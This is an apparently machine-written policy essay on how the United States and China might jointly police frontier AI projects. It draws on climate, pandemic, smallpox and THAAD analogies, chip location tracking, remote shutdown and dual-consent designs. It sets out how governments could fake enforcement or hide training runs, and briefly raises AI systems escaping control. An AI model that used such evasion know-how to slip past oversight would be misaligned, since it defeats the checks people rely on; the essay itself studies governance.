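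Inspectors inside a data centre could check what the chips are doing, perhaps by rerunning a sample of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. They might also limit the connections between groups of chips so that the groups cannot train a large model together. A clean result shows that the firm is complying. To learn whether the authorities are enforcing the rules, inspectors would also need to ask when national officials last visited and what they found.

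Power use and network traffic are the closest AI equivalents to a plume of CFC-11, but they are much easier to disguise. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could reliably identify a training run from its power use if the operator wanted to hide it. Small projects are even harder to detect. Scher cites an estimate that around half of the algorithmic advances in two leading models each took the equivalent of fewer than eight top Nvidia chips to develop, and he knows of no method that would find every cluster of that size. Even a clear signal would only show that a banned project existed, as the spikes at Gosan did for CFC-11.

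People can reveal more than machines about how hard a government is trying to enforce the rules, if inspectors talk to the right ones. The proposed schemes rely mainly on interviews with researchers. Customs officers and prosecutors would be better witnesses to enforcement because they know which cases their superiors dropped, though their government could coach them. Whistleblowers may provide the only direct evidence that senior officials connived in a violation. They would have to come from inside a ministry, since an engineer could expose a secret project but not an order to leave it alone. Scher suggests offering whistleblowers and their families asylum, along with rewards modelled on those of the American securities regulator, which has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010. Beijing and Washington would each find it hard to distinguish such a programme from recruiting spies.

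Scher comes closest to the problem of effort when he discusses search warrants. He thinks they would probably have to be international to avoid "lax self-policing", and issued at short notice to prevent tip-offs. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives its members a right to demand such inspections, but none has ever used it. International searches would partly replace each power's own policing, so the other would have less need to judge how hard it was trying. But each power would have to let foreign inspectors search its private companies, which it might refuse for commercial reasons even if it had nothing to hide.

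### Signs of effort, and how to fake them

The two powers could instead agree to report what their enforcers do, in a form that the other side can check. A dishonest partner could fake any single measure:

| Measure | What a serious enforcer could show | How a partner could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise audits of private data centres | Randomly chosen visits, some of which find violations | Warn the firms, or arrange for harmless sites to come up |
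| Refused licences for chips or computing | Refusals to plausible buyers, with reasons | Get friendly shell companies to apply, then refuse them |
| Prosecutions | Cases against large firms, with penalties greater than the profits | Prosecute small firms or political enemies |
| Time from tip to action | Prompt raids, even on embarrassing tips | Move the chips first, then raid an empty building |
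| Undercover purchases | Sellers who turn away the other power's agents | Identify the agents and warn the sellers |

Refused licences would be a better measure for AI than they are for fentanyl precursors, because a company that wants thousands of advanced chips has few places to buy them and may have to apply for a licence. Time from tip to action is harder to fake than the number of audits, since the side that sent the tip knows when it sent it and may be able to watch the building. Penalties matter as well as prosecutions, because a factory could treat a CFC-11 fine of $34,000 as a cost of doing business.

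Each side could also use its own intelligence to estimate what share of banned projects the other catches. Suppose the United States independently learns of 20 banned projects in China, and Chinese police had already recorded 12 of them. This suggests that the police catch about 60 percent. If they had recorded 30 projects in all, the total is probably around 50, including about 12 that neither government has found. (The numbers are invented, but ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way.) Each side could deposit an encrypted, dated list of its cases before the comparison so that neither could add names afterwards. The estimated catch rate would still be too high if both governments mainly found the conspicuous projects, or if Chinese spies had seen the American list.

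The share of offenders caught is a useful measure of enforcement in an industry with many small offenders, such as foam making. But only a few third parties could build a leading AI model, and a government might catch nearly all of them while sheltering one that it valued. To rule that out, the other government would need access to the sheltering government's own laboratories and data centres, where the sheltered project's results would eventually turn up.

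## Climate and pandemics: what shared threats did to the rivalry

People who want the United States and China to police AI together often hope that a shared danger will outweigh the two countries' suspicion of each other. In the trust-threshold model, such a danger should make every result short of full cooperation worse. In the earlier illustration, it might lower the payoff from exploiting an honest partner (T) from 6 to 4, from neither side enforcing (P) from 2 to −2, and from being betrayed (S) from −6 to −8. The required probability of an honest partner would then fall from 0.67 to 0.5. The two countries have faced at least two shared dangers, climate change and epidemics, and they cooperated on both for a time before largely stopping. The United States and the Soviet Union were at least as hostile to each other, yet they helped rid the world of smallpox.

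### Climate deals and departures

Before 2013 each country treated the other as a reason to do little about climate change. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set no limits for China, and American senators refused to accept limits that did not also apply to China. In April 2013 the two governments set up a climate working group, and in June Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed to cut the use of HFCs, a family of refrigerant gases that warm the climate. In November 2014 they announced national targets together in Beijing. The United States would cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 26–28 percent below their 2005 level by 2025, and China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030. The announcement helped other countries to accept the Paris Agreement a year later.

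Neither leader had to concede much to the other. Each chose his own target, and the Paris Agreement had no penalty for missing one. Xi also had domestic reasons to burn less coal. Smog in Beijing had become a political embarrassment, and Chinese companies already led the world in making solar panels.

President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, complaining among other things that it let China build more coal plants. He was objecting to how much China would gain relative to the United States, not accusing it of cheating. The United States left in November 2020 and rejoined under President Biden on 19 February 2021, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program.

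Biden's climate envoy, John Kerry, wanted to keep climate separate from disputes over trade, human rights and the origins of COVID-19, as Reuters reported in *U.S. climate envoy Kerry urges China to keep politics out*. Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, told him on 1 September 2021 that this was impossible. Wang said that the Americans called climate cooperation an "oasis" in the relationship, but that an oasis surrounded by desert would sooner or later become desert too. He also told Washington to stop treating China as a threat and a rival, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2021).

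Wang may have been making a plausible prediction, that officials who defend cooperation with a hostile country will eventually lose the argument at home, whatever the subject. Or he may have been demanding concessions elsewhere in return for Chinese help on climate. Beijing did not hold strictly to that condition. Ten weeks later, at the Glasgow climate conference, the two governments promised to work together on methane and to revive their working group, although most American tariffs and sanctions remained. Relations had improved a little by then. Meng Wanzhou, a Huawei executive whom Canada had arrested at American request, had gone home in September, and Biden and Xi were about to hold a video summit.

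China followed through on Wang's warning in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. Beijing cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended five kinds of cooperation, including climate talks and the counter-narcotics work (*The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures*, 2022). Some of this cooperation, such as taking back Chinese citizens who had entered the United States illegally, mattered more to Washington than to Beijing.

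China kept acting on climate after it stopped discussing it with the United States, installing about 87 gigawatts of solar power in 2022 and about 217 in 2023. It was building solar farms for its own reasons, so it lost little by withholding the talks. Kerry returned to Beijing in July 2023, and that November the two governments issued a joint statement named after Sunnylands, the Californian estate where their envoys had met. They backed tripling the world's renewable power by 2030 and said that their 2035 targets would cover all greenhouse gases.

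China kept its promise about the targets after Trump gave notice in January 2025 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement again. That September, Xi announced that China would cut its emissions of all greenhouse gases by 7–10 percent from their peak by 2035. Many analysts thought the cut too small, but it had the scope that China had agreed to at Sunnylands.

The second American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect on 27 January 2026. A month later, the United States gave notice that it would also leave the 1992 climate convention on which the agreement rests, and that exit will take effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). The United States sent no official delegation to COP31, the climate conference in Antalya that November. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman who went anyway, said there that Americans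 had told their partners the first withdrawal was an aberration and had then elected Trump again, as Reuters reported in *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* (2026).

COP31 ended without its main pact. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected a draft that had no clear references to curbing fossil fuels. China accepted the draft, according to 1news.az's *Antalya deadlock*. A delegation sent by Trump would probably not have closed that gap. But the United States and China had reached deals before or during the 2015, 2021 and 2023 conferences, and this time they were not negotiating.

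### Disease: from SARS to COVID-19

Chinese officials concealed SARS, a deadly respiratory disease, for months in 2002 and 2003. After foreign criticism, the government dismissed the health minister and Beijing's mayor, and then worked more closely with American specialists. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) kept an office in Beijing and placed an adviser inside China's disease-control agency to help train outbreak investigators. When a new bird flu, H7N9, appeared in 2013, Chinese scientists quickly published its genetic sequence and sent a sample to the CDC in Atlanta within two weeks.

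The two countries also worked side by side during the 2014 Ebola epidemic. American soldiers built treatment centres in Liberia, Chinese military engineers built another in its capital, and a Chinese laboratory team tested samples in Sierra Leone. Neither government could blame the other for Ebola, and both wanted African governments to see them helping.

This cooperation had weakened before COVID-19. The New York Times reported in August 2018 that China had withheld newer H7N9 samples from American laboratories for over a year, as trade tensions grew. The CDC was also shrinking its Beijing office. *Under Donald Trump, key CDC US staff in China fell to 0* (Greenberg, 2020) reports, from the agency's own figures, that its staff in China fell from 47 in March 2019, including eight Americans, to 14 that December, including three Americans. The programme for detecting new outbreaks went from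 four Americans and ten Chinese to no Americans and five Chinese. Reuters' *US slashed CDC staff inside China prior to coronavirus outbreak* gives almost the same totals but dates the higher one to January 2017, so the cuts may have been more gradual than the CDC's dates suggest.

Rivalry explains only part of this. Congress had given the CDC about $600 million after the Ebola epidemic to look for outbreaks worldwide, and the money ran out in 2019. The CDC planned to reduce the programme from more than 50 countries to ten, not including China, and the White House chose not to ask for money to keep it there. Linda Quick, the CDC's adviser inside China's disease control agency, left in July 2019 after learning that her post would end in September, according to KFF's *CDC Epidemiologist Embedded With China’s Disease Control Agency Left Post In July*. She left during a bitter trade dispute, but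 budget planners could have cut her job even if relations had been better.

A doctor in Wuhan warned colleagues about a new respiratory disease on 30 December 2019, and local officials accused him of spreading rumours. Tom Frieden, a former head of the CDC, told Greenberg that American staff in Beijing might have given Washington an earlier warning. But they would have had little time, because the Chinese government declared an emergency on 20 January. The local officials who silenced the doctor would also probably not have told American staff about the disease.

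The two governments then argued about who was at fault. A Shanghai team published the virus's sequence on 11 January, and the authorities closed its laboratory for "rectification" the next day. The CDC offered to send experts, but China let in only a World Health Organization (WHO) mission that included two Americans, in mid-February. On 25 February the US secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, accused China of mishandling the epidemic through censorship (Taylor, 2020, *U.S. axed CDC expert job in China months before virus outbreak*). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested in March that the US Army might have brought the virus to Wuhan, and Trump began to call it the "Chinese virus".

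The dispute over the virus's origin made sharing data riskier for Beijing. Some American officials suspected that the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, while many virologists thought it had spread from animals at a market. Records of the first patients might have helped settle the question, but they might also have incriminated China. WHO's investigators complained in early 2021 that they had received summaries instead of the raw data. In July, China rejected a second study that would have audited laboratories. Even an innocent government might have refused, given what Americans were already demanding. Missouri sued China over the pandemic and in 2025 won a default judgment of about $24 billion for hoarding protective equipment.

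Trump began to withdraw the United States from WHO in 2020, accusing the organization of helping China mislead the world. Biden stopped the withdrawal on his first day in office. Trump ordered another on 20 January 2025, citing WHO's handling of COVID-19 and complaining that China paid far less than the United States. That withdrawal took effect a year later. Partly out of anger at not receiving data about COVID-19, the United States had left the main body through which it could have asked China for data about the next epidemic.

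### Smallpox, 1958–1980

In May 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed that WHO wipe out smallpox, whose most common form killed about a third of its victims. *A Pox on Your Narrative*, by the historian Erez Manela, describes how Washington showed little interest for seven years. The Americans were paying for a campaign against malaria, in which the Soviets had no role, and Zhdanov's plan would have given Moscow the initiative. The smallpox programme meanwhile had five staff and a budget of $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

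Cold War rivalry delayed the campaign to eradicate smallpox but later helped to get it started. By 1965 the malaria campaign was failing and the Vietnam War was damaging America's reputation in poor countries. President Lyndon Johnson wanted an inexpensive way to show that he believed in international cooperation, so he endorsed the Soviet proposal to eradicate smallpox. WHO began an intensified campaign in 1967, when the disease still killed about two million people a year. Smallpox was gone ten years later, and WHO certified this in 1980.

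The Soviets supplied most of the donated vaccine. Between 1958 and 1979 they gave more than 1.4 billion doses directly to other countries, compared with more than 190 million from the Americans, according to *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, a chapter of WHO's official history by Fenner, Henderson and colleagues (1988). Donors gave another 465 million doses through WHO, of which 298 million were Soviet and 2.4 million American, according to a companion chapter, *Vaccination in the Intensified Programme*. The Soviet share was therefore about 83 percent. The total of roughly two billion donated doses leaves out what the affected countries made themselves, about 250 million doses a year by 1971, although Manela describes it as the number used in the whole campaign.

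The United States, however, gave more in dollar terms, about $25 million between 1967 and 1979 compared with the Soviet Union's $8.8 million, partly because donors valued vaccine at around half of what it cost to make. So each power could claim to have given the most. International help totaled only $98 million, very little compared with either country's military budget.

Manela thinks American and Soviet cooperation against smallpox lasted because the two countries' leaders gave it little attention after approving it. Donald Henderson, the American who ran the campaign from Geneva, dealt with Soviet health officials who shared his view of the science. WHO took credit that neither power would have given the other. When some Soviet vaccine batches failed quality tests before 1971, Henderson told his colleagues to settle the matter quietly, and the Soviet laboratory improved its vaccine. He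 could not have handled COVID-19 this way, with the press and the American and Chinese governments watching.

Henderson also asked American and Soviet diplomats to press health officials in countries that were slow to cooperate. This was a mild form of joint policing, and neither power needed to trust the other's motives, because each could see whether vaccination teams had reached the villages. The vaccinators had a much easier task than AI enforcers would. Most governments wanted the vaccine, and vaccinators only occasionally used force, as when a team in India broke into a village leader's home at night and held him down to vaccinate him.

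Both powers joined the campaign to eradicate smallpox largely to win favour in Asia and Africa. Fear of the disease was not the main motive, since they had already stopped it from spreading at home. They were still paying for vaccination and border checks, which eradication would make unnecessary.

Soviet scientists were meanwhile developing smallpox as a weapon. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme who moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote that the programme had kept tons of the virus. As the disease disappeared, countries stopped vaccinating and their people became more vulnerable to the weapon. The Soviet Union had therefore made its secret stock more valuable by helping to eradicate smallpox. Similarly, a power that shut down other countries' AI projects would gain more from hiding one of its own.

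### Four tests for a shared threat

Four features of a danger help to explain why the powers cooperated against smallpox and failed over COVID-19:

| Test | Climate change | COVID-19 | Smallpox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does blame fall on one side? | No, each blames the other | Yes, mostly on China | No |
| Does action cost an advantage in the rivalry? | Little in 2014, more as China came to dominate clean energy | Yes, openness could embarrass or incriminate Beijing | Hardly |
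| How soon does the harm come? | Over decades | Within weeks | Already present and steady |
| Can one side withhold cooperation as punishment? | Yes, at little cost to itself | Yes, by keeping back data, staff or money | Yes, but poor countries would suffer more than the rival |

Blame does not always prevent cooperation. China hid the SARS outbreak, yet it worked more closely with the United States afterwards. SARS had killed nobody inside the United States, relations were fairly good, and Beijing had admitted fault by sacking senior officials. None of this was true of COVID-19, which killed more than a million Americans and came during a trade war.

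The speed of harm is the least reliable guide to whether a shared threat will lead to cooperation. Climate change did harm slowly, which let both governments put off expensive measures. But COVID-19 spread so quickly that governments closed borders and competed for masks before they could organise a joint response. Conditions for cooperation were better after SARS, which was frightening but limited and left governments years to prepare for the next outbreak.

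Whether a power can punish a rival by ending cooperation depends on which side wants the cooperation more. The Soviets promised vaccine only one year at a time and could have stopped after any quarrel with Washington. They kept sending it through the Vietnam War, probably because stopping would have angered the countries they were courting and barely hurt the Americans. In 2022, by contrast, Beijing suspended climate talks that Washington valued highly and China could do without.

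### Loss of control of AI

A serious loss of control over an AI system would resemble COVID-19 more than smallpox when it came to blame. The system would come from a particular company, whose government would have reason to hide the computer logs showing what had gone wrong. If somebody in Texas had altered a Chinese open-weight model, the two governments could argue for years about the origin. The incidents of 2026 have led them to agree on a channel for warning each other, but sharing logs would be more incriminating than sending a warning. They could agree before any disaster on what data to hand over and which neutral laboratory would examine it, as WHO's reference laboratories examined smallpox vaccine.

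AI compares worst with the earlier threats in how much cooperation could weaken one rival against the other. Neither Cold War superpower lost ground to the other by giving away vaccine, whereas the United States and China both expect advanced AI to bring them wealth and military power, so each would worry that a freeze favoured the other. Stopping third parties is less risky for them because it protects the lead that both have over everybody else. They might therefore find it easier to police others than to restrain themselves, although other countries would resent an arrangement that looked like a cartel.

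Governments may spend years disputing whether loss of control of AI is likely at all, as they did over climate change, and then face a sudden crisis like COVID-19 with only days to respond. A limited accident that harmed neither country badly might help the United States and China cooperate, as SARS did, but a disaster might make cooperation harder. No government can choose which of these comes first.

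Either power could also withhold enforcement, for instance by relaxing its checks on smuggled chips after a quarrel over Taiwan. If both equally feared losing control of AI, the threat would be hard to believe, since a rogue system built with those chips could harm the country that had let them through. But a government might think that a few months of slack checks carried little risk, as Beijing probably thought about a few months without climate talks. If one government were clearly more frightened, the other could demand concessions in return for its help, as Beijing has done with fentanyl.

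The analogy is weak in several places. Only weapons laboratories wanted smallpox, but many people want more capable AI, including the third parties that would have to give it up. Doctors had used smallpox vaccine for more than 150 years before the eradication campaign, while researchers have no proven way to keep a highly capable AI under control. One hidden coal plant would barely affect the climate, but a single hidden AI project could escape control.

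## Missile defence in South Korea and trackers in chips: policing tools that threaten the partner

Tools that let a government find and shut down an AI project it feared abroad might also work on its partner's projects. The United States faced a version of this problem in 2017, when it placed a missile defence system in South Korea to guard against North Korea, and China concluded that the system's radar weakened Chinese nuclear forces. Since 2025 the two governments have had a similar argument over whether American AI chips can report their location or be shut down from abroad.

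### Telling defence from offence

A security dilemma arises when what one state does for its own safety makes another less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the example of the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet that size could also raid another country's coast or cut off its colonies, so Germany had reason to worry whatever the British intended.

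Jervis thought the security dilemma would almost disappear if states could tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A state that only wanted to be left alone could then buy defensive weapons, and its neighbours would get some warning if it started buying offensive ones. Diplomats between the world wars spent a lot of time trying to separate the two. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga thought this was hopeless, because a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Britain's foreign secretary, John Simon, replied that many weapons clearly belonged to one group or the other, even if the line between them was blurred. Jervis mostly agreed with Simon. Forts are defensive because they cannot move. Anti-aircraft missiles are harder to classify, since Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them.

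Jervis adds that even a peaceful state will want offensive weapons if it has promised to fight a country that attacks another. Joint policing would be a similar promise. Each power would need ways to stop AI projects on other countries' territory, and defences that only protect its own territory cannot do that.

Nuclear weapons complicate the distinction further. A nuclear power feels safe when it knows it could retaliate after an attack, so a rival's missile defences can look like preparation for striking first.

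### What the radar can see

North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in January 2016, and on 8 July the United States and South Korea announced that American forces would deploy Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD) in South Korea. THAAD's interceptors can hit incoming missiles up to about 200 km away. China objected mainly to the AN/TPY-2 radar that guides them.

The radar has two modes. In terminal mode it directs the battery's own interceptors, and South Korean newspapers put its range at 600 km, enough to cover North Korea but not to look deep into China. In forward-based mode it tracks missiles early in flight and passes the data to distant defences, including those protecting the United States. The same newspapers put its range in that mode at 1,800 to 2,000 km. Washington said it would use terminal mode. But Mostly Missile Defense's *THAAD Radar Ranges* (2016), by the American analyst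 George Lewis, points out that both modes use identical hardware and a crew can switch between them in eight hours or less by changing the software and communications.

Lewis also explains why published estimates of the range ran as high as 3,000 km. The range depends on how strongly the target reflects radar waves (its radar cross-section, σ), how long the beam dwells on it (*t*), and how clear a signal the operator needs (the signal-to-noise ratio, *N*):

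range ∝ (σ × *t* / *N*)^(1/4).

The radar's range increases with the fourth root of the time its beam dwells on each target. Dwelling ten times as long therefore extends the range only 1.78 times, and the radar can track only a tenth as many targets. Lewis's baseline range is 870 km, for a warhead with a radar cross-section of 0.01 square metres and a dwell time of 0.1 seconds. A missile's upper stage reflects much more than a warhead, so the radar can detect it from much further away.

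Li Bin, a Chinese arms control scholar, set out Beijing's technical worry in *The Security Dilemma and THAAD Deployment in the ROK* (2016). Designers make the nose and sides of a warhead smooth so that they reflect little radar, but the back is rougher. A radar in South Korea would face the backs of warheads flying over north-eastern China. In peacetime, the United States could use it to observe Chinese tests and learn to tell real warheads from decoys. In a war, it could track a missile headed for the United States early enough to give American interceptors more time and more attempts.

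In RSIS's *South Korea's THAAD* (2016), Wu Riqiang of Renmin University calculated that the THAAD radar could detect most of the Chinese strategic missiles aimed at the continental United States, assuming it could detect warheads 1,500 km away. He thought this would undermine China's deterrent without neutralising it. But China had few missiles that could reach the United States and was believed to store their warheads separately. If an American first strike destroyed most of these missiles, even a small defence might stop the rest.

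Sankaran and Fearey (2017), in *Missile defense and strategic stability*, disagreed. They calculated that the radar could detect a typical warhead at about 800 km under assumptions that favoured the radar, and at about 600 km under more realistic assumptions. From a site near Seoul, it would briefly detect missiles on only one of the Chinese flight paths they plotted, and China could avoid even that by firing at a steeper angle. They added that American satellites already detect missile launches by their heat. Fearey worked at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, but anyone can check the calculation.

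The disagreement is largely about σ, the warhead's radar cross-section. Sankaran and Fearey tried values up to 0.025 square metres, but Li had already objected that such estimates describe the front of a warhead. If the radar cross-section from the back were 0.1 square metres, ten times their typical figure, their 800 km radar range would increase to about 1,400 km, close to Wu's assumption. Neither side gave a measured figure for a Chinese warhead. The actual site, at Seongju in the south-east, is further from China than the one Sankaran and Fearey modelled, which slightly strengthens their case.

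Lewis found both governments' claims plausible. He thought China could tell which mode the radar was in, but that nothing technical or legal would prevent a quick switch. He told a reader that he believed American officials who said they had no intention of switching, but that "intentions can change". Switching to forward-based mode would make the interceptors in South Korea largely useless, according to The Strategist's *The AN/TPY-2 radar and second-strike guarantees*. This would reassure Beijing only if it believed that Washington would put South Korea's protection ahead of its own in a nuclear war.

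Early in 2016 the United States offered China a technical briefing on THAAD. A Chinese spokesman answered that the matter was not simply technical and that the system exceeded the peninsula's defensive needs. Sankaran and Fearey concluded that Beijing was mostly worried about the American alliance with South Korea. The alliance was surely part of China's concern, but a briefing would not have settled the technical question either. American engineers could have described how the radar was set up, but China would still have had to guess how the United States would set it up in a crisis.

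### Retaliation and the "three no's"

China punished South Korea, which had provided the land, rather than the United States, which owned the system. The Jamestown Foundation's *Back to Normal?* reports that Korean entertainers began disappearing from Chinese television in August 2016. That October, Korean media reported that Chinese officials had told travel agencies to send 20 percent fewer tourists to South Korea. After the Lotte group gave up a golf course for the battery, inspectors visited its supermarkets in China, and 87 of the 112 closed. Lotte lost an estimated $2.2 billion. Beijing never admitted to sanctions, and it did not restrict the Korean semiconductors and display panels that Chinese factories needed.

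Quartz (2017) reports that the number of Chinese tourists to South Korea was more than 60 percent lower between March and October 2017 than a year earlier, and cites a South Korean parliamentary estimate of $6.8 billion in losses. The Korea Economic Institute's *South Korean Losses from China’s THAAD Retaliation Continue to Grow* puts the tourism loss at $7.7 billion and adds that Hyundai sold over 300,000 fewer vehicles in China that year.

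South Korea and China reconciled on 31 October 2017. The day before, South Korea's foreign minister had told parliament that Seoul did not intend to add more THAAD batteries, join a regional missile defence network, or form a military alliance with the United States and Japan. These became known as the "three no's". The radar stayed, with its range unchanged, but South Korea had limited how many such radars it would host and what it would connect them to. This partly addressed Wu's complaint that China feared the unpredictable future of missile defence more than the present system.

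Daum's *Beijing wags finger at Seoul on Thaad, Three Nos* reports that no official text spells out the three no's. In its statement, South Korea said only that China had expressed concerns and that Seoul had explained its positions. The official who negotiated the statement later said it was neither a promise nor an agreement. In response, China's foreign ministry insisted that the two sides had reached an agreement, according to Jeong's *China Responds to THAAD 'Three No's Agreement' Denial*. The vague wording let both governments end the quarrel, but it gave China little protection if Seoul later changed its mind. A third country that agreed to host monitoring equipment for an AI agreement might want clearer terms, since it too could be harmed by a dispute between the United States and China.

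### Chips that report where they are

In May 2025 eight members of the US House of Representatives introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require companies such as Nvidia to add location verification to AI chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Smugglers often buy chips legally through a shell company in a country such as Malaysia, then relabel them and ship them to China.

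Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one popular method of checking a chip's location. A trusted server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. The server uses the delay to calculate the chip's maximum distance. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond, so a round trip of ten milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,000 km away. A smuggler could delay the reply to make a chip seem more distant, but could not make a chip in Shenzhen reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur fast enough to appear to be in Malaysia.

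Some in Washington wanted to go further and stop chips from starting up in forbidden locations, a proposal described in Lilly's *US Bill Aims To Crack Down On Smuggling NVIDIA's AI Chips*. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to resume selling its H20 chip to China, China's cyberspace regulator summoned the company to explain the chip's "backdoor security risks". The regulator mentioned the American lawmakers' proposals and said that unnamed American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown, according to TRT World (2025). Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely, CTV News reported. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) explains that a summons is not usually a penalty under Chinese law. Beijing may also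 have wanted to steer Chinese buyers towards Chinese chips.

The American bill has since changed. The version that a House committee approved by 42 votes to none in March 2026 required neither tracking technology nor remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The chip industry's association still called the bill's requirements untested and possibly unworkable. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could comply. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed it, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

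Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to put the measure into the annual defence bill, which had yet to pass. The measure would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring on advanced chips sent abroad. Nvidia meanwhile said it would make specialised cloud companies outside the United States use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can show American government auditors where the chips are.

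China's regulator was therefore right that tracking was feasible, or nearly so. Nobody has publicly shown that the H20 can be shut down remotely, and the pending law would not add that ability. But Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before operating. The issuer could then stop the chips by refusing to renew their licences. As with the radar, Beijing has to judge the device by what a later American government might do with it.

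Location data alone could also worry Beijing. Joint policing would require knowing where advanced chips are, but an attacker could use an exact map of China's data centres to choose targets.

### The June 2026 suspension

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Fortune (2026). The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* reported that Anthropic disabled the models for all customers, including Americans, to ensure it complied. Amazon's cloud service said Anthropic had asked it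 to revoke access in every region, the same article reported. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the order. The government withdrew it on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

MacCarthy (2026) writes in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that American officials issued the order at least partly because they suspected that people in China could use American models to attack critical infrastructure in the United States. But the order also cut off allies. MacCarthy calls it a kill switch and expects it to make other countries more reluctant to give up Chinese models.

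The suspension lasted only 18 days and affected two models from one company, so it is weak evidence of how often Washington would do this. But it shows that officials can suspend friends' access at a few hours' notice without publishing a reason. A Chinese negotiator could cite it against any policing tool that ran through an American company's servers.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that a state making a bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to disable the project, first by covert sabotage and, if necessary, by open attack. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and thought the threat would preserve stability by deterring such bids. They suggested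 that governments make the steps of escalation clear to each other and build data centres far from cities.

Critics, including Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Unlike a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable, a dangerous training run may look like ordinary work. Sabotage also has to succeed before the project does, whereas nuclear retaliation only has to punish the attacker, and a developer may have copies of its model elsewhere. A state that expects sabotage has good reason to hide its work or hurry. Defenders of the idea answer that leading projects are large enough for spies to follow, and that a state may hold back even if unsure whether its rivals would act.

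The proposal relies on each power being able to disable the other's projects, but partners in joint policing would want some assurance that their permitted projects were safe. A power without that assurance would bury and disperse its data centres, making it harder for inspectors to check whether it was keeping the agreement.

### Why the tools carry over to the partner

A data centre in a third country may use the same chips as one in China or Texas, with similar software and power and cooling controls. A covert method of disabling one could therefore disable the others. Distance partly separated the radar's targets in South Korea, but it does little to separate data centres because the reach of malicious software doesn't depend on distance.

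Open force is harder to turn against the partner than quieter methods are. An air raid that could wreck a data centre in a weakly defended country would face much stronger defences in China or the United States, and the victim would know whom to blame and could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The partner may therefore find the quieter methods more alarming, even though they would do less harm to the third country.

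Joint policing could raise the trust threshold considerably if it also gives the partner a tool that it could turn on the power's own data centres. If this lowers the power's payoff from being betrayed (S) in the original illustration from −6 to −14, the threshold rises from 0.67 to 0.8.

### Four ways to reassure the partner

The two powers could hold the tools jointly, with a mixed team that plans and carries out every operation. Neither could then use the team's tools without the other's knowledge. The team could act fairly fast once both governments agreed, but each side would have to give up a lot of secrecy. A covert cyber tool usually exploits a flaw that its victim does not know about. If Washington showed such a tool to Chinese colleagues, Beijing could fix the flaw in its own data centres, which would reassure it, but it could also warn a client or use the flaw against somebody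 else. Each side would probably contribute its second-best tools and keep the best for itself.

Under dual consent, neither power could act without the other's approval, but each could keep secret how it found a target. Britain and the United States applied this principle to the Thor missiles based in Britain around 1960, which could be launched only if an officer from each country turned a key. Similarly, AI chips could be designed to accept a shutdown command only if both governments had digitally signed it.

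Engineers would have to choose whether the two signatures shut a chip down or keep it running. If both powers must sign to shut it down, each can protect its own data centres, but each can also shelter its clients by refusing to sign. If both must sign to keep it running, as a jointly issued version of Foster's licence might require, either can stop it by withholding a signature, even in the partner's data centres. Neither design would restrain a cyber weapon or a bomber that one power owned outright, because the owner could build another without the lock.

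Dual consent also takes time. In 1977 the Americans needed about a week to confirm the Soviet warning about South Africa's test site, but a developer who expected a shutdown could copy a model to another country within hours. In the illustration, suppose dual consent brings S back up to −6 but delay lowers the value of successful cooperation (R) from 10 to 9. The threshold then falls from 0.8 to 0.73. If delay lowers R to 8, the threshold returns to 0.8, so the safeguard no longer lowers it. The two governments could save time by agreeing in advance on what evidence would justify a shutdown, and perhaps by pre-approving a temporary halt in such cases.

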